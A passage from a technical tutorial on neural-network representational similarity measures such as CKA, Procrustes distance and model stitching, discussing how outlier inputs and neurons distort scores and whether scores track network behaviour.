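In the example, the score is 0.70 when the outlier has moved 45 times the typical length of a response, and 0.20 when it has moved 100 times that length. One input among thousands must move far to change the score much, but large networks do produce such outliers.

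Such a shift may have no effect on what the network does. The next layer's output stays the same if the weights into each of its neurons are perpendicular to v, so someone could also introduce the shift on purpose.

### An outlier in both networks

If both networks map the same input far from the others, the term ttᵀ dominates both Gram matrices, and CKA tends to 1 however the networks represent the other inputs. This happens even if the two networks move that input in unrelated directions, because a Gram matrix does not record the direction.

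Networks A and C from the running example have a CKA of 0.02, but one extra input can raise it to nearly 1. Suppose we add a fifth input to which their existing neurons respond with 0, and give each network a third neuron that responds with 50 to this input and with 0 to the others. The response vectors for the original inputs have a length of about 5. CKA between A and C is now (200 + 2,000²) / (10,001 + 2,000²), or 0.998. If we instead compare the enlarged A with a copy whose third neuron always responds with 0, CKA is 0.05, although the two agree on all four original inputs.

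The next table again covers 10,000 inputs with a participation ratio of 25. One outlier has 100 times the typical length and lies along a direction the other inputs do not use.

| Networks compared | CKA | Debiased CKA | Normalized Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, except for an outlier in one | 0.20 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Unrelated, except for an outlier in both | 0.96 | about 0 | about 1.0 |

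Procrustes distance is also affected, but less. Debiased CKA is unaffected here because the outlier's only large inner product is with itself, on the diagonal. If two inputs move together, debiased CKA is affected too, because their inner product with each other lies off the diagonal.

### Two cubes and ten classes

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from an identical cube placed 1.1 away, so that a flat boundary separates the two. They then moved the second cube in a random direction and compared the points before and after the move. Distances within each cube stayed the same, but linear CKA fell below 0.2. By the formula above, it should level off near 0.11, and the same algebra puts it below 0.2 once the cube has moved about 11, less than the typical distance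 of 13 between two points in the same cube.

RBF CKA also fell below 0.2 when its bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, the score did not change. In 1,000 dimensions nearly all distances are close to the median, so almost any two sets of points would score 1 with a bandwidth this small, and the unchanged score is not a sign of robustness.

Their second test used the kind of convolutional network that Kornblith and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They recorded the activations of the last layer before the output for 10,000 training images and fitted a linear classifier to them, with about 91 percent accuracy. They then moved the activations for one class at a time in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved versions, averaged over the ten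 classes, quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90 percent accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered the score, but only at much greater distances.

These tests show that CKA can fall when nothing useful has changed. Davari and colleagues made the shifts by hand, so the tests don't measure how often training produces them.

### Dominant images in large vision networks

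Large image classifiers do produce such outliers. Researchers who compute CKA between all pairs of layers in a very deep or very wide network often find a large block of consecutive layers that score close to 1 with each other. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the block to a small group of images, although it could naturally be read as a sign that these layers do little.

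They studied ResNets, convolutional networks in which each small group of layers adds its result to its input, and found that a single principal component carried most of the variance in every layer of the block. A few images had values on this component that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another. A plain image in a shade of blue taken from one of these photographs activated the first network even more strongly than the photograph did.

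When Nguyen and colleagues removed the most dominant 10 percent of images and recomputed CKA, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, removing 1 percent was enough. They used an unbiased estimator throughout, so debiasing does not remove the block. The dominant images' activations point in similar directions, so the inner products between them are also large.

In line with the theorem, layers within one network score close to 1 because they share their dominant images, and two training runs score low when their dominant images differ. For example, if each run places a different tenth of the images far from the rest, CKA between the runs approaches (1/9)², or about 0.01, even if the other 80 percent are arranged identically.

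Dominant images also affect comparisons between stages of training. The block appeared early, but the images that caused it kept changing. In one network, a dominant image lost its large activations at epochs 120 and 240, and CKA between the network and its final state was low at those same epochs. Someone who saw only the CKA curve might conclude that the network had reorganized twice.

The dominant component does not seem necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues penalized it during training whenever it exceeded 20 percent of a layer's variance. The block disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, from 94.4 to 94.5 percent for the 164-layer network on CIFAR-10 and from 74.1 to 75.1 percent for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. Networks from separate training runs also became more similar to each other. The penalty may have had other effects, so the gain in accuracy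 does not prove that dominant components are harmful.

### Very large activations in language models

Many language models have outliers in both the rows (tokens) and the columns (neurons) of the activation matrix. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that extreme values in the layer outputs occur at a few tokens, mainly the first token of a text and tokens with little meaning, such as a period. These values appear in the same few neurons, persist through the middle layers and fade in the last ones.

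A neuron that is huge on some tokens and small on the rest can dominate CKA. A neuron that is similarly large on every token does not, because centering removes its mean. Suppose two models read texts of 512 tokens, and in each model one neuron responds with 8,000 to the first token of every text and with about 0 to the others. Suppose also that the remaining activations have a typical length of 100, a participation ratio of 25 and nothing in common between the models. The first tokens then contribute a variance of about 125,000, against 10,000 for everything else, and CKA is 0.9997. Without the first token of each text, CKA falls to about 0. Debiasing would not help, because the first tokens of different texts have large inner products with each other.

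Activations of about 8,000 do occur in some models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured peaks of about that size in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the largest activations in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B were only 30 to 40 and occurred in the final layers. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variance, while models without them needed hundreds of components. The same CKA score can therefore depend on two directions in one model family and hundreds in another.

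In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on CKA directly by comparing Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B on 200 texts. They found a CKA of 0.99 between middle layers, although the two models scored 24.5 and 82.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. That gap alone is weak evidence against CKA, since two models can represent a text similarly even if one reasons worse about it. Removing the neurons with the largest average activations gave stronger evidence. Before the removal, the first 15 layers of the small model all had the same best match, layer 6 of the large one. After the top 1 percent of neurons were removed from each model (20 of 2,048 in one and 25 of 2,560 in the other), the best matches moved closer to the layers at the same relative depth. However, no layer of the small model matched layers 16 to 26 of the large one, and the last layers still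 scored only 0.38.

All five models that Yang and colleagues surveyed had outlier neurons, the largest of which averaged 32 to 83 times the median neuron. The two models from the same lineage shared 93 percent of the neurons in the top 1 percent. A fine-tuned model is therefore likely to share the outliers of the model it came from, which pushes CKA between them toward 1.

A similar pattern appears in the Pythia family, but its cause is unsettled. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compared Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters and found that layers 4 to 22 all scored close to 1 with one another. Only 3 of the 24 layers had their best match at the same depth. Corresponding layers averaged 0.898 both with and without debiasing, but 0.06 when the smaller model was untrained. The paper concludes that the similarity is real. These checks rule out chance, but outliers that both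 models develop during training could still produce the high scores. Recomputing the scores without the neurons with the largest activations would show whether they do.

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) used CKA to compare neighboring layers within the same model. The first principal component hardly changed from layer to layer, and CKA fell where the second and third components changed, for example at layers 4 and 12 of one model. Changes in the ten largest components taken together did not track CKA. In most of the models studied, three directions largely determined how far CKA fell between layers with thousands of neurons.

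### Deleting the small components

If a few directions decide the score, the others can be removed without affecting it. Ding and colleagues tested this in 2021 on the last layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 neurons per layer. They deleted principal components from the smallest upward and compared what was left with the full layer. At each step, they also trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to tell positive from negative film reviews. With all components, the classifier was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

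To judge when an index had detected the loss, Ding and colleagues used as a threshold the average distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

| Index | Components deleted before the distance exceeds the standard | Accuracy of the classifier at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 percent | 75 percent |
| Procrustes distance | about 85 percent | 70 percent |
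| CKA | 97 percent | 63 percent |

The CKA score did not change noticeably until only about 23 of the 768 components were left. By then, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The formulas for CKA and Procrustes distance predict this order. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the components, then comparing a layer with what remains of it gives

CKA = √(Σ λᵢ² over the kept components / Σ λᵢ² over all), c = √(Σ λᵢ over the kept components / Σ λᵢ over all),

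where c is the cosine behind Procrustes distance. As an illustration, let the second component have half the variance of the first, the third a third, and so on down to the 768th. Keeping only the largest 23 gives a CKA of 0.99, while c is 0.72 and the normalized Procrustes distance is 0.75.

The test is limited because its standard differs between indices, each of which responds differently to a change of starting weights. PWCCA, the first index to react, also rated the seventh layers of two copies with different starting weights as further apart than the seventh layer was from any layer compared with it within one copy. Another limit is that the classifier measures what someone could read out of the layer, which may differ from what BERT itself uses.

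Amplifying one direction can lower CKA as much as deleting many. Davari and colleagues multiplied artificial representations with 1,000 dimensions by random invertible matrices, and CKA fell to about 0, even though a linear readout could undo the change. When the entries of such a matrix have a mean well away from zero, the matrix stretches one direction far more than the others. If the original representation has 1,000 equally strong directions, its CKA with the stretched version then tends to 1/√1,000, or about 0.03.

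### Finding out what drives a score

The easiest check is to plot each principal component's share of the variance for both networks. If the largest component carries 90 percent of the variance, it accounts for at least 98.8 percent of the sum of squared variances. When this holds in both networks, CKA is close to the squared cosine between two response patterns, one from each network, and one can report it as such. The plot does not show whether the component comes from a few inputs or from a difference spread across the whole input set.

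Splitting the numerator of CKA by input shows whether a few inputs dominate the score. Each input's contribution is the sum of its row after multiplying the matching entries of the two centered Gram matrices. In the earlier example, the fifth input contributes 80 percent of the numerator for A and C. If a few inputs dominate, one can remove the top 1 percent and then the top 10 percent from both networks, center again and recompute the score. With language models, it makes sense to start with the first token of each text.

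Removing the dominant inputs narrows the claim that a similarity score can support. The networks of Nguyen and colleagues did respond unusually to images with blue backgrounds, and a score computed without those images leaves that out. The dominant inputs may even be the ones of interest, for instance if fine-tuning changed a model's response to a rare kind of prompt. Reporting the scores with and without these inputs, and describing what was removed, avoids having to decide which score is correct.

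When a few neurons decide the score, researchers remove columns instead. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studies how a language model's activations change when its input is altered. Before computing CKA, it removes from both matrices the five neurons with the highest variance on the unaltered input. This requires neurons that correspond, as they do within one model or between a model and its fine-tuned version. In the running example, removing the first neuron from each matrix leaves u2 in A, u3 in B and u2 in C. CKA is then 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C, which ranks the pairs correctly.

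For separately trained networks, one can remove each network's largest principal component. Nguyen and colleagues found that this greatly weakened the block in their networks. But the largest components of two networks may not correspond. In the running example, removing them leaves u2 in A and u1 in C, so the networks' CKA is 0 even though they agree on every output.

Large directions can also contain much of what a model has learned. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) silenced one neuron at a time in a language model and tested it on 57 school and professional subjects. Silencing lowered accuracy by 4 percent or more for only 12 of about 2,300 neurons, but by 14.6 percent for the most important one. Yang and colleagues trained the small Qwen model to imitate the large one's activations. When they left the largest neurons out of that objective, the small model's final score on MATH-500 was 5.6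 percent instead of 11.3 percent. Researchers should therefore report a score without the top directions alongside the full score, not in place of it.

A less drastic option is to rescale the responses. In most current language models, each attention block first normalizes its input, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that this step reduces values in the thousands to a moderate size. Activations recorded after normalization are therefore closer to what the next block works with. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which uses CKA to train compressed models, avoids activations from before normalization partly for this reason. Dividing each response by its length has a similar effect in any network, and it turns the inner product into a cosine.

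Rescaling discards differences in length, which may matter, and does not fully remove the outliers' influence. After normalization, the tokens with extreme values become nearly identical vectors, so they still form a tight group. Nguyen and colleagues saw this with the cosine version of CKA. The dominant images were still similar to each other and unlike the rest, and the block became weaker but did not disappear. In one network, the group contained 14 of 128 images, enough to affect the score even when all the vectors had equal length.

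Indices based on neighbors go further and ignore large distances altogether. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, propose one called manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA). For each input i, it finds the k nearest other inputs and gives each of these neighbors j the weight

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − δᵢ) / σᵢ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two and δᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbor. All other inputs get 0. The scale σᵢ differs from input to input and makes every row of the table add up to the same number s. An outlier's row then counts no more than any other, however far away the outlier is. After subtracting the row means, the index is the usual cosine between the two tables:

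MKA = (⟨K, L⟩ − s²) / √((‖K‖² − s²)(‖L‖² − s²)).

Islam and colleagues repeated the test with two groups of points that move apart. RBF CKA fell as the groups separated, while MKA leveled off at a higher value. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the block of similar layers was much fainter under MKA and vanished in the later layers. A simpler variant, which computes RBF CKA using only the k nearest neighbors, often did about as well but depended more on the choice of k. On a benchmark of similarity indices, MKA had the best average rank for vision models, but ordinary RBF CKA did better for the two language models tested, BERT and ALBERT.

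Neighbor-based indices do not capture how groups of inputs are arranged relative to each other. If one network places cats close to dogs and another places them close to trucks, the neighbors within each group can be the same in both, and the score will not reflect the difference. These indices also remain sensitive to dominant directions that affect all inputs. In A and B, inputs 1 and 2 are nearest neighbors, as are inputs 3 and 4, whereas in C the pairs are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. With k = 1, A therefore shares every neighbor with B and none with C, which gives the same wrong ranking as CKA. This happens because the strong first neuron of A determines which inputs are close.

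## Testing whether a score follows what the networks do

Networks A and B in the running example have a CKA of 0.9999 but disagree on half of the inputs, while A and C have a CKA of 0.02 but agree on all of them. This example was built by hand, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur in trained networks. To find out, researchers collect networks whose behavior differs by known amounts and check whether those that differ more in behavior also score as less similar on an index.

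### Ranking distances against behavior

Ding and colleagues set up such a test in 2021. They wanted an index to respond to changes that affect what a network can do and to ignore changes that do not. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a set of representations that differ in some respect, such as the starting weights or the layer.
2. Measure one behavior for each, such as the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on it.
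3. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
4. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and its difference in accuracy from the reference.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists.

The test uses the best representation as the reference because two networks with equally low accuracy may make entirely different mistakes, in which case a large distance between them would be correct.

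The language models were versions of BERT, and the vision models were small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows Spearman correlations, averaged over layers when the behavior is a property of the whole network. PWCCA has no results for vision because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

| What varies | Behavior | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: starting weights, layer | Classifier accuracy, question answering (QNLI) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
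| BERT: starting weights, layer | Classifier accuracy, film reviews | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| BERT: starting weights, deleted components | Classifier accuracy, film reviews | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning run | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
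| ResNet: starting weights, layer | Classifier accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.49 | – |
| ResNet: starting weights, layer | Classifier accuracy, house numbers | 0.37 | 0.36 | – |
| ResNet: starting weights | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.04 | 0.06 | – |

The high correlations in the first two rows are easy to achieve. Accuracy changes strongly with depth and only weakly with the starting weights, so any index that distinguishes early layers from late ones will do well. PWCCA does worse in those rows because it is so sensitive to the starting weights. CKA does worse in the third row, as expected from its insensitivity to small components.

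The HANS row is the most informative. It covers 100 models that share one pretrained BERT and differ only in the random choices during fine-tuning. All had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. On HANS, which contains pairs that share many words although the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences only, and the distances still correlated with differences in HANS accuracy. PWCCA had the strongest correlation, followed by Procrustes distance and then CKA, and the differences between the indices were statistically significant for most layers. But a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank.

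Procrustes distance had the best average for language, at 0.58, but CKA (0.56) and PWCCA (0.54) were too close behind for this to settle much. On the two image tasks with varying layers, CKA led by Spearman correlation, while Procrustes distance led by Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, on the same data. No index did well when pretraining also varied or when the images were corrupted, and Ding and colleagues published these cases as a challenge for later indices.

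Differences in accuracy are also a coarse measure of behavior. Suppose the correct answers to the four inputs of the running example are +, −, + and +. A is wrong only on input 4 and B only on input 3, so both have an accuracy of 75 percent, although they give different answers to half of the inputs. An index that gives A and B a high similarity score would therefore do well on a test based on accuracy.

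### Twenty-four indices and no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde et al., 2024), a larger benchmark, includes a test that avoids this problem. It applies six tests to 24 similarity measures on vision, language and graph networks. Two of the tests use the networks' predictions. For each architecture, they compare ten networks that differ only in random seed, which gives 45 pairs. One test correlates the similarity score with the difference in accuracy between the two networks in each pair. The other correlates it with the difference in their outputs, using, for instance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are.

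In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) reran these two tests with the 24 measures and four new ones. The table gives Spearman correlations for eight settings. A positive correlation means that networks scored as less similar also tend to differ more in behavior.

| Network and behavior | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Best of the 24 | Best new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.35, uniformity difference | 0.43, AD-CKA |
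| SmolLM2, accuracy | 0.48 | 0.46 | – | 0.57, another Procrustes variant | 0.58, AD-CKA |
| BERT, outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.56, neighbor ranks | 0.41, multi-scale distance correlation |
| SmolLM2, outputs | 0.52 | 0.36 | – | 0.57, distance correlation | 0.74, AD distance correlation |
| ResNet-18, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.36, CKA | 0.38, multi-scale CKA |
| ResNet-101, accuracy | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.16, CKA | 0.18, multi-scale CKA |
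| VGG-11, accuracy | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.18 | 0.24, RSA | 0.32, AD distance correlation |
| VGG-19, accuracy | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.11, PWCCA | 0.19, AD distance correlation |

Of the 24 measures, seven rank first in at least one of these eight settings, and only CKA ranks first in two. PWCCA, which did best on HANS, has negative correlations for BERT here. The uniformity difference compares only how evenly each network spreads out its inputs. It ranks first in the first row, but its correlation in the second row is −0.13.

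Many of these top correlations could be due to chance. With 45 independent pairs, an unrelated measure's correlation would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.15, and the highest of 24 such correlations would average about 0.3. The 45 pairs are not even independent, because they come from only ten networks. The top values for ResNet-101 and both VGG networks are therefore weak evidence that any of the 24 measures follows accuracy. The correlations with SmolLM2's outputs are much stronger, and CKA does reasonably well there.

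The new measures that begin with "AD", for alternating diffusion, compare several layers at once. Khandaita and Gerken convert each layer's centered Gram matrix K into a table of probabilities for a random walk between inputs, by rescaling K and adding 1/n to every entry. They then multiply the tables of several layers to get one table for the whole network. The rows and columns of K sum to zero, so the added constant drops out of every mixed term, and the product is

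1/n in every entry, plus a multiple of Kₘ ⋯ K₂K₁.

AD-CKA amounts to applying the CKA formula to products of Gram matrices. The multi-scale versions raise one layer's Gram matrix to the power t. This raises the variance of every principal component to the same power, so the largest components dominate even more than they do in ordinary CKA.

Using several layers seems to help with language models. On Ding and colleagues' challenge tasks, AD-CKA reached Spearman correlations of 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numerical reasoning, compared with at most 0.24 and 0.12 for the older indices. (The column headings for the two kinds of rank correlation are swapped in the new paper.) Layers spread over the whole network worked best for predicting accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for predicting outputs. Khandaita and Gerken report the best selection for each test, which gives AD-CKA an advantage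 that the single-layer measures did not have.

Which index follows behavior best can depend on which networks are compared. Bo and colleagues (2024) found that RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance follow behavior better than linear regression does. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) object that this comparison pooled trained networks with randomized ones. Training drastically changes both the geometry of a network's representations and its behavior, so an index that only separates trained networks from randomized ones will correlate well with behavior. Linear regression can reweight and mix neurons, which hides part of the change in geometry. Yamins and Nayebi expect linear regression to follow behavior better than the other three measures among networks that all perform well, but they have not tested this.

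A benchmark result therefore applies to the kind of variation the benchmark covers. Testing whether CKA follows a particular behavior in a particular family of models requires a small benchmark of that family, with the behavior measured directly.

### High scores for networks that learned different things

The benchmarks mostly compare networks trained on the same task, but in 2022 Davari and colleagues compared three kinds of network with the same architecture. The first learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. The second learned the same images with random labels, so it could only memorize them. The third kept its random starting weights. They trained five copies with different seeds and computed CKA layer by layer.

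In the early layers, the first network had high CKA scores with both of the others, but the convolution filters in the first two layers looked completely different across the three networks. Linear classifiers trained on the activations also showed that the three networks' features were not equally useful. A high CKA score in an early layer is therefore no evidence that two networks have learned the same features, or that either has learned anything.

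The scores may still describe the geometry accurately. An early layer is only a step or two away from the image, and even random filters tend to keep similar images close together. The untrained language models in the section on chance similarity also resembled each other. Davari and colleagues used CKA without debiasing, and early convolutional layers are wide, so chance may also have raised the scores. Filters that look different are only weak evidence that the representations differ, because two sets of filters can span much the same space.

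Identical representations do not determine what a network does with them. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves this for training updates using Fisher alignment, which measures how far two tasks would change the weights in the same directions. It constructs two tasks with exactly the same representations, so their CKA is 1, but their Fisher alignment at the output layer is 0. A task compared with itself also has a CKA of 1, but its alignment is 1, so no formula can recover the alignment from CKA alone.

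### Low scores for networks that compute the same function

Yamins and Nayebi prove that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their CKA is as close to 0 as one likes. The construction only needs copies of neurons:

1. Start with a layer of two neurons whose centered responses, u₁ and u₂, have length 1 and are perpendicular.
2. In the first network, replace neuron 1 with M copies and divide its outgoing weights equally among them. The next layer receives the same input as before.
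3. In the second network, do the same with neuron 2.
4. The centered Gram matrices are now M·u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ and u₁u₁ᵀ + M·u₂u₂ᵀ.
5. Their inner product is 2M, and each has a squared norm of M² + 1.

Hence

CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

The score is 0.8 with 2 copies, 0.20 with 10 and 0.02 with 100. The 100-copy case has the same variances as networks A and C in the running example and differs only in that A and C produce them with a few strong neurons instead of many copies. Mean CCA is 1 in every case because a linear map converts either representation into the other.

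Rescaling ReLU neurons can also change similarity scores without changing a network's output, and it doesn't require copying any neurons. In a deep linear network, inserting an invertible matrix that the next layer undoes can do the same. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) had to allow for this in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, where they trained a network to predict similarity scores from other networks' weights alone. They made its predictions independent of the order of neurons, but not of every change that preserves the output, because some of those changes alter the scores.

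The proof uses 100 exact copies of one neuron, which trained networks rarely contain, but milder cases do occur. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares models that predict the properties of materials from the arrangement of their atoms. In the final layers, the transformer ORB v2 had a CKA below 0.4 with each of three message-passing models, including MACE. Linear readouts from ORB v2 and MACE still predicted some properties about equally well. The models differ in their other predictions, so they do not compute the same function, but the result shows that two networks with a low CKA can be similarly useful for a given task.

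As a remedy, Yamins and Nayebi also propose removing duplicate and unused neurons, scaling the responses of each remaining neuron to length 1, and then computing CKA, so that every distinct neuron counts once. In the running example this gives 1 for A and C and 0.5 for A and B, which is the right order. But in trained networks, a neuron that carries only noise would count as much as one that the output depends on. Near-duplicates are also harder to remove than exact ones. Yamins and Nayebi suggest a second version that weights neurons by how strongly the next layer depends on them, which should reduce the problem with noise. They prove properties of both versions but do not test either on trained networks.

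### When equal outputs do force similar representations

Copying or rescaling neurons can change a network's internal activity without changing its output. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network with no room for such variation has few ways to solve a hard task.

Their first theorem concerns a layer with d neurons in each of two networks. It assumes that an affine map (a linear map plus constants) exactly converts the activations of one network into those of the other, both in this layer and in the next. They call a ReLU neuron "used" if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer uses its output. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of this design can solve the task. Then at least m of the first network's d neurons have an exact counterpart in the second, up to scale.

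This is because a ReLU neuron's output bends at the point where the neuron switches on, and a linear map cannot remove that bend or move it to other inputs. If the next layers match, the bends must match too, and so must the neurons that cause them.

A second theorem requires a match only in the final layer. If the networks are minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant neurons, a match in any layer implies a match in the layer before it. The theorem has exceptions, but they have probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that the match applies to attention heads and to the neurons inside each block, while the states passed between blocks agree only up to an affine map.

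Trained networks may not meet these conditions. In the network that Raghu and colleagues studied, 25 directions in a layer of 512 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the network's accuracy, so the layer was probably far from minimal. Yamins and Nayebi say that future work must check both minimality and the assumption that training avoids the exceptional weights.

The theorem guarantees even less when outputs agree only approximately. In the version that allows errors, a mismatch in the final layer can grow by some factor with each layer back toward the input. If the factor is 2, the mismatch could be about 1,000 times larger ten layers earlier. Two networks with nearly equal outputs may therefore have very different early layers without contradicting the theorem.

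Whether networks that perform equally well have the same geometry also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the random starting weights continue to affect the geometry, and two networks with independent starting weights have a CKA below 1 with probability 1. This is a modest result, because a CKA of 0.999 would satisfy it. For another loss function, they prove that networks that reach the global minimum on two separate samples approach the same Gram matrix as the samples grow.

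### Sufficient but not necessary

These results fit Almudévar and Ortega's statement that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. They define both in terms of the information that a given family of predictors, such as all linear maps, can use. Two representations are representationally similar if maps in the family can recover each exactly from the other. They are functionally similar for a task if, once the family can use one of them, the other adds no usable information about the task, whichever comes first.

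To prove sufficiency, let ψ be the map that turns the first representation into the second, and let h be the best predictor of the task from the second. Applying ψ and then h predicts the task equally well from the first representation. The same argument works in the other direction. The proof assumes that the input determines the answer to the task and that composing two maps in the family gives another map in the family, as it does for linear maps. The condition is not necessary, because two networks can differ in details irrelevant to the task.

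Almudévar and Ortega checked this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models. They measured representational similarity as the share of variance in one layer that a fitted map predicts from the other, taking the lower of the two directions. They measured functional similarity with model stitching, which the next section explains. As the share of variance approached 1, so did the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low shares also kept their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, functional similarity was higher for sorting images into 20 broad classes than into the 100 detailed ones, with rare exceptions near the top of the scale. All the models were image classifiers, and every comparison was within one type of architecture.

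In the fully connected networks, linear CKA closely followed the share of variance that a fitted map could recover when the map could only rotate, reflect and rescale (R² = 0.94). Networks A and B show why a CKA near 1 is still not sufficient for similar behavior. The table gives the share of variance that each family of maps can recover in both directions.

| Pair | Rotation and overall scale | All linear maps | Polynomials | Same output |
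|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | on half of the inputs |
| A and C | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | on all inputs |

The theorem requires exact recovery, but linear maps between A and B leave one percent of the variance unrecovered. That one percent is the second neuron, which alone determines the output.

With polynomials, A and B do meet the condition, because multiplying the two neurons of either network gives the second neuron of the other. The theorem then applies, so a suitable polynomial readout could produce B's outputs from A's activations. But the networks' own output layers compute something else, so A and B still disagree on half of the inputs. Using the sufficiency result to infer equal behavior from equal representations therefore also requires assuming that the two output layers use their activations in corresponding ways.

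How close to 1 must CKA be before it guarantees anything? A bound by Yamins and Nayebi gives an answer for linear CKA. Suppose the second layer is at least as wide as the first, and let R² be the share of its variance that the best affine map predicts from the first. One can rewrite their bound as

1 − R² ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA) / p).

Here p is the participation ratio of the second layer, and r is the number of dimensions in which the two Gram matrices differ after scaling them to equal size. For A and B, r is 2 and p is 1.02, so the unexplained share is at most 0.0198. The best rotation with rescaling leaves 0.0197 unexplained, so the bound is almost exact in this case.

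The bound is much less helpful for wide layers. With r = 1,000 and p = 20, a CKA of 0.99 gives an upper limit of 1 on the fraction of variance left unexplained, which guarantees nothing. CKA would have to be 0.999999 to guarantee that at most 1 percent of the variance is unexplained. The vision experiment suggests that real pairs of layers usually do better than this worst case, but most reported scores are too low to provide this guarantee. A high R² does not guarantee a high CKA either, since the networks with copied neurons have an R² of 1 and a CKA near 0.

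### Why measure geometry when behavior agrees

Ding and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on comparing outputs alone, even if outputs are what matters. A handful of tasks cannot cover every way two representations might differ, and a distance computed from the activations may point to a difference in behavior that nobody has thought to test.

The best example is the set of 100 fine-tuned BERT models. They behaved much alike on ordinary sentences, so comparing their accuracy there would have revealed little, but the distances between their activations on those same sentences were related to their performance on HANS. The same indices were almost useless for numerical reasoning and corrupted images. A large distance is therefore a reason to look for differences in behavior, but networks may still behave differently when the distance is small.

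Geometry can also matter when the outputs agree on every available input. A and C give the same four answers, but the neuron that decides the output has values of 0.5 and −0.5 in A, and 5 and −5 in C. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 disturbs every neuron, A's answer changes about 31 percent of the time, and C's changes less than once in a million. The CKA of 0.02 would be a misleading measure of what the two networks compute on clean inputs, but it reflects a real difference in how strongly they represent the feature they both use. That difference matters to anyone who plans to compress the networks, add noise to them or train them further.

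## Model stitching

Model stitching, unlike the indices so far, requires running one network on the other's activations. The early layers of one network (the sender) process an input, a small trained map converts their activations, and the late layers of another network (the receiver) compute an output from the result. If the combination performs about as well as the receiver alone, the receiver can use the sender's activations. The score has meaningful units, such as percentage points of accuracy. The method's weakness is that training the map can produce correct answers even when the sender's activations have nothing in common with the receiver's.

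### The procedure and its origin

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They counted two image representations as equivalent if the combined networks, which they called "Franken-CNNs", performed as well as the originals. According to *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021), Lenc and Vedaldi found that some early layers of a network trained to recognize places were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier.

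The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer in each network and freeze all the weights of both.
2. Connect the two layers with an affine map. For convolutional layers this is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every image position. For transformers, the same map applies to every token.
3. Train only the map, usually to make the stitched network give the correct labels on the training set.
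4. Measure the stitched network's accuracy on the test set and compare it with the receiver's own.

Bansal and colleagues call the difference the stitching penalty:

penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the receiver.

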